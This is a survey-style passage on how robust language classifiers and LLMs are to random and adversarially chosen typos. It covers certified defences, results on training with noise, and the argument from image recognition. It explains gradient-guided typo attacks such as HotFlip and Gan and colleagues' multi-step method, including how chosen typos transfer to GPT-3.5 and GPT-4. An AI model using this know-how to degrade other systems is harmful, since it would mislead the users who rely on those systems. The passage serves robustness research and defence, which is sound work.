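*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) certifies RoBERTa's robustness by deleting words at random. It makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes each word in each copy with a fixed probability p, usually 80% to 95%, and has RoBERTa classify what remains. The final classification is the most common answer. If an attacker has replaced r words, all of them are deleted from a copy with probability pʳ, and the attack then can't affect RoBERTa's answer for that copy. The attacker can therefore change only a limited share of the answers.

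If the winning class has at least a share a of the votes and the runner-up at most b, the answer is safe for

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p\!\left(1 - \frac{a-b}{2}\right) \right\rfloor$$

word edits. With p = 0.9, a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, this gives five. Because the program estimates the shares from random samples, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

On AG-News, accuracy on clean text was 93.3%, compared with 94.8% for ordinary RoBERTa, and the median text was safe against two word edits. On IMDB, accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 93.5%, and the median was also two edits. On one dataset for detecting spam emails and two for detecting unreliable news articles, the median was six to eight edits.

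Replacing a word counts as one edit however badly the attacker misspells it, so these certificates also cover typos in first and last letters. They protect against any change to a few words, whereas robust encodings protect against one small change to every word. They also require running the model thousands of times for each text.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improved the method by deleting more words from longer texts, which can usually spare them. This increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50%, while accuracy on clean text fell by at most two points compared with the earlier methods.

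They acknowledge that the number of edits is only a proxy for whether the meaning is preserved. Deleting the single word "not" from a film review can reverse its verdict, and a classifier certified to ignore that edit would then give the wrong answer.

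## Whether robustness to ordinary typos carries over to the worst case

Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy over the same set of errors, so a model that is robust to those errors in the worst case is also robust to them on average. The converse does not hold, because an attacker needs only one typo that makes the model fail.

Good average performance does limit how bad the worst case can be, but often not by much. Suppose that every sentence has n equally likely edits, and that a classifier fails on a share μ of all the edited sentences. If W is the share of sentences with at least one harmful edit, then

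$$\mu \le W \le \min(1,\, n\mu).$$

For a given average failure rate across edits, an attacker who tries every edit succeeds on the fewest sentences when the harmful edits are concentrated in a few of them, and on the most when each vulnerable sentence has only one harmful edit. With 100 possible edits per sentence and an average failure rate of 1%, the attacker might succeed on only 1% of the sentences or on all of them.

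### A hundred tries

If each edit independently had a 1% chance of causing a failure, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Real edits are not independent, because different typos in the same word tend to hide the same information, and a sentence that the classifier barely gets right is vulnerable to many different typos.

In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) took 1,821 film-review sentences and replaced each character with every other letter of the alphabet, one at a time. A BERT model trained to classify sentiment gave the right answer for 94.6% of the altered sentences. If the failures were independent, 100 tries per sentence would fool the model on 99.6% of sentences.

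A random edit made BERT misclassify a sentence about 5% of the time. Pruthi and colleagues tried every allowed single edit on a similar BERT model, usually far more than 100 per sentence, and found at least one that caused an error in about half of the sentences the model had classified correctly. An attacker who can choose the edit is therefore much more likely to cause an error than a random typo is. No edit worked on the other half of the sentences, so the failures clearly cluster in fragile sentences, though the comparison is rough because the two studies allowed different edits.

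### Training on one kind of error and testing on another

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested directly whether robustness to one kind of error carries over to another. They trained charCNN translators on different kinds of noise and tested each on several kinds. For the gradient-chosen edits, they used the HotFlip method to make one edit in every word. These edits were replacements, insertions, deletions and swaps, in the same proportions as among natural errors. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English.

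| Training text | French, natural | French, chosen | German, natural | German, chosen | Czech, natural | Czech, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19.17 | 5.36 | 17.24 | 5.50 | 13.55 | 5.93 |
| Natural errors | 33.23 | 6.65 | 32.14 | 5.99 | 23.06 | 5.42 |
| Scramble, key and natural mixed | 30.74 | 7.08 | 29.78 | 6.14 | 20.59 | 5.89 |
| Gradient-chosen edits | 23.65 | 31.94 | 21.72 | 26.51 | 15.57 | 19.42 |
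| Ensemble | 30.27 | 30.01 | 31.11 | 25.06 | 20.46 | 17.03 |

Training on natural errors greatly improved translation of text with such errors, but it did almost nothing against adversarially chosen edits, and in Czech the score on those edits fell slightly. Mixing three kinds of noise in training, as Belinkov and Bisk had done, did not help against them either. Training on adversarial edits improved both scores in all three languages, though it helped much less with natural errors than training on natural errors did.

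The "ensemble" is a single model. Half of its noisy training examples contained chosen edits, and the other half contained natural errors or full scrambles. It handled both natural and chosen errors well, and on clean text it scored within one point of the model trained only on clean text. In this experiment, a translation model needed both kinds of error in training to be robust to both.

The natural errors differ from the chosen ones in type as well as in how harmful they are. Comparing chosen edits with random edits of the same four types is a fairer test of the difference between the average and worst case.

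| Source language | Trained on random, tested on random | Trained on random, tested on chosen | Trained on chosen, tested on random | Trained on chosen, tested on chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 32.62 | 13.60 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
| German | 27.35 | 10.79 | 27.38 | 26.51 |
| Czech | 19.67 | 8.60 | 20.02 | 19.42 |

Training on adversarially chosen edits protected against random edits just as well as training on random edits did, but training on random edits gave only limited protection against adversarial ones. This asymmetry appeared in every language tested, as expected.

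However, the experiment's design exaggerates the weakness of models trained on natural or random noise. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked these models on test sentences that already contained the same kind of noise, but attacked the other models on clean sentences. They consider this fair because each model receives the kind of text it was trained on, but it means the noise-trained models had to translate sentences containing both the original noise and the attack's edits. The French model trained on natural errors might have scored higher than 6.65 if the attack had started from clean text.

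The experiment also tested only one architecture, trained on fairly small collections of TED talks. The test attack was the same fast, one-shot method that generated the training examples, so the scores do not show how the models would perform against a more thorough search.

### Why chosen edits only partly prepare a model for human errors

Worst-case robustness does not guarantee robustness to errors outside the attacker's set. The next table shows how much of the lost translation quality Ebrahimi and colleagues' models recovered through training on chosen edits. The percentages are calculated from their BLEU scores, with the model trained on clean text as the baseline.

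| Errors in the test text | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| Natural errors | 24% | 31% | 16% |
| Full scramble | 9% | 13% | 11% |

The models recovered most of the loss from neighbouring-key errors, which replace one letter, as the attack could also do. They recovered little of the loss from full scrambles, which are usually far outside the set of changes the attack could make.

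Natural errors fall in between. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that their four simple edits account for 70% of natural errors in French, 80% in German and 64% in Czech. The languages rank in the same order by recovery, but three are too few to establish a pattern.

Recovery was far below these percentages, so coverage cannot be the whole explanation. The attack could not produce words already in the model's vocabulary, but people often write such words by mistake, for example when they confuse two French words that sound alike. The guarantee also requires good performance against the true worst case, which a one-shot attack only approximates.

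### When a model withstands only the attack it trained on

Huang and colleagues show how misleading such an approximation can be. They trained small character-based networks to classify film reviews and allowed up to three typos per review. Each letter could be replaced only by one particular neighbour on the keyboard, which left few enough versions to check them all, though one review still had 1.4 million. The table gives accuracy in percent.

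| Training | No typos | HotFlip attack | All versions checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Random typos added | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| HotFlip typos added | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Verified training | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

After training on HotFlip typos, the model lost only four points of accuracy to the same attack, but an exhaustive check found harmful typos for most of the reviews on which the attack had failed. One typo that HotFlip missed, "sern" for "seen" in "you've seen them a million times", reversed the classification.

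Only verified training, which uses Huang and colleagues' calculated ranges, remained robust, at 73.1%. Jones and colleagues reported 74.9% for this method, the same score that the HotFlip-trained model achieved against HotFlip.

Training on random typos raised true worst-case accuracy by 3.4 points. It helped more in a test of sorting news by topic with up to two typos, raising accuracy from 65.1% to 72.0%. HotFlip training reached 81.6% on that test and verified training reached 87.1%. Random training was the weakest of the three methods on both tasks. It can therefore help in the worst case, although it made BERT slightly more vulnerable in Pruthi and colleagues' test.

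### Random and chosen typos in reasoning problems

LLMs cope better with random typos than the models of 2018 did, but chosen ones still do much more damage. Gan and colleagues, in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, developed an attack on questions that require several steps of reasoning. It repeats the following procedure until it has made the required number of typos:

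1. It uses gradients to find the words that most influence the model's output.
2. It creates a batch of altered questions. Each has one new typo in a randomly selected word from this list. The typo is a neighbouring-key error, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space.
3. It runs the model on each version and keeps the one that makes the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question" most probable.

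The attack is meant to make the model answer wrongly, and it uses the apology as a target that suits any question. This is an indirect way to cause wrong answers, so a more direct attack might do better.

Gan and colleagues compared four typos chosen in this way with four random typos of the same types. The table shows average accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) and academic multiple-choice questions (MMLU).

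| Model | No typos | Four random typos | Four chosen typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 47.5 | 38.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 45.3 | 45.0 | 37.0 |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.8 | 49.2 | 40.1 |

Random typos lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points, while typos chosen to cause errors lowered it by 8 to 12. (The paper gives Gemma's drop as 6.3 points, but the scores differ by 8.3.) Testing with random typos alone would have made Gemma and Vicuna look almost immune to typos.

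Accuracy fell further with more edits. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 38.6% with one chosen typo and to 19.2% with eight. Nearly half of the altered words were nouns, and in the mathematics problems the attack often altered words such as "many", "total" and "each". Its most frequent edit was an extra space, so some of the damage did not come from misspelling.

The typos used against Vicuna-33B were chosen with Mistral-7B's gradients and still worked. Some typos therefore harm several models, and an attacker may not need access to the target model. On a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, eight typos chosen with Mistral lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 72% to 58% and GPT-4's from 88% to 81%. Gan and colleagues take GPT-4's smaller losses as a sign of human-level comprehension. But these typos were the worst the attack could find for Mistral, and typos chosen for GPT-4 itself could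 do more harm.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made a more tightly controlled comparison, though it replaced whole tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads, instead of introducing typos. The study tested six small language models. At each randomly selected position, it used gradients to shortlist 50 replacements and kept the one that made the text least predictable for the model. The control put random tokens in the same positions.

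Chosen tokens did more damage than random ones in all six models, at both noise levels and by both measures. With up to 30% of tokens replaced, GPT-2's output differed from its original output by 64% for chosen tokens and 57% for random ones. This gap is much smaller than the one for reasoning problems. One likely reason is that the attacker could choose the replacements but not their positions, although the two studies also measured very different things.

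Random typos still cause errors in newer models, including GPT-5.4, and an attacker who chooses the typos can cause at least as many errors with the same kinds and number of edits. Zhu and colleagues found that random swaps in 10% of the words lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score by 13 points.

### The argument from image recognition

Researchers in image recognition have argued that failures on random noise and failures under attack have a common cause. The best-known version of this argument comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They define the error set as all the images that a classifier gets wrong. Robustness to noise depends on how often a randomly altered image lands in this set, and robustness to attack depends on how far a clean image is from the nearest image in the set.

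For a linear classifier, one quantity determines the other. Such a classifier adds up the pixel values with fixed weights and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose that random noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel causes errors at a rate μ. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance is about 0.23.

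Noise typically moves an image with n pixel values a distance of σ√n, which is about 5.5 for the 3,072 values of a small colour picture, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy image is. Random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out in the classifier's total, but an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up. A classifier can therefore have a low error rate under noise even when there is an error very close to the clean image.

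Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found their nearest errors at roughly the distances this formula predicts. They also used a theorem that holds for any classifier. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A developer has to reduce the error rate under noise to move errors further than this from noisy images. The theorem concerns images that are already noisy, so it does not by itself explain attacks on clean ones.

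In the training experiments, training on random noise made the networks more robust to attack, and adversarial training made them more robust to noise. Each method worked best against the kind of error used in its training.

However, both methods lowered accuracy on images with fog or altered contrast. On the most severe contrast changes, the adversarially trained network scored 55%, compared with 86% for the ordinary one. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits withstood small attacks better than an ordinary one but did no better on noisy images.

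Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, give a reason to doubt that all errors are alike. On an artificial image task with practically unlimited training data, ordinary mistakes were mostly on images close to the true boundary between classes, which people also find difficult. Attacks found errors almost everywhere, including on images that were easy to classify. Restricting the attacks to images that the task could produce reduced the number of adversarial errors by 90%. Training with random noise had a similar effect, which agrees with Ford and colleagues. The ordinary mistakes in this study were on clean images, so the result does not contradict the claimed link between noise and attacks.

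### Does the argument fit text?

The argument applies only loosely to text. An attacker on images succeeds by combining thousands of changes, each too small to see. A sentence has far fewer places to make a change, and each typo alters at least one whole character. Attackers on text usually make about as many edits as the random noise they are compared with, and their advantage comes from choosing which edits to make. The calculation with repeated tries describes this advantage better than the geometry of images does.

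There is a comparable theorem for sequences of symbols, but it promises little for short texts. As Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, state it, the theorem applies when noise affects each of n positions independently. If a share μ of the noisy texts causes errors, then the share of noisy texts within b replacements of an error is at least

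$$1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\mu}.$$

For μ = 1%, this guarantees that half of the noisy texts are near an error only if b is at least 2.3√n, or about 23 replacements in a sentence of 100 characters. Random noise in 10% of the characters would make only about ten, so the theorem does not show that an attacker could cause an error with fewer changes than the noise makes. In a document of 10,000 characters, b must be at least 230, while the noise would make about 1,000 replacements. Long documents are therefore more like images in this respect, although the theorem does not require the altered text to stay readable.

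The experiments on text also show less transfer than those on images. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that training translation models on random edits gave some protection against edits chosen to cause errors, as the image argument would suggest, but training on natural errors gave almost none. Some design choices, such as character input, may even improve one kind of robustness and harm the other, though the evidence for this comes from different tasks.

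Ford and colleagues' practical advice does apply to text. They recommend testing every adversarial defence on random noise too, which is much easier than finding the worst case. None of the failed image defences they examined had improved accuracy on noisy images. For text, a developer can test a defended model on typos drawn at random from those the attacker can use. If the model still makes many mistakes, its worst-case accuracy can be no better, even if a particular attack fails to find the errors.
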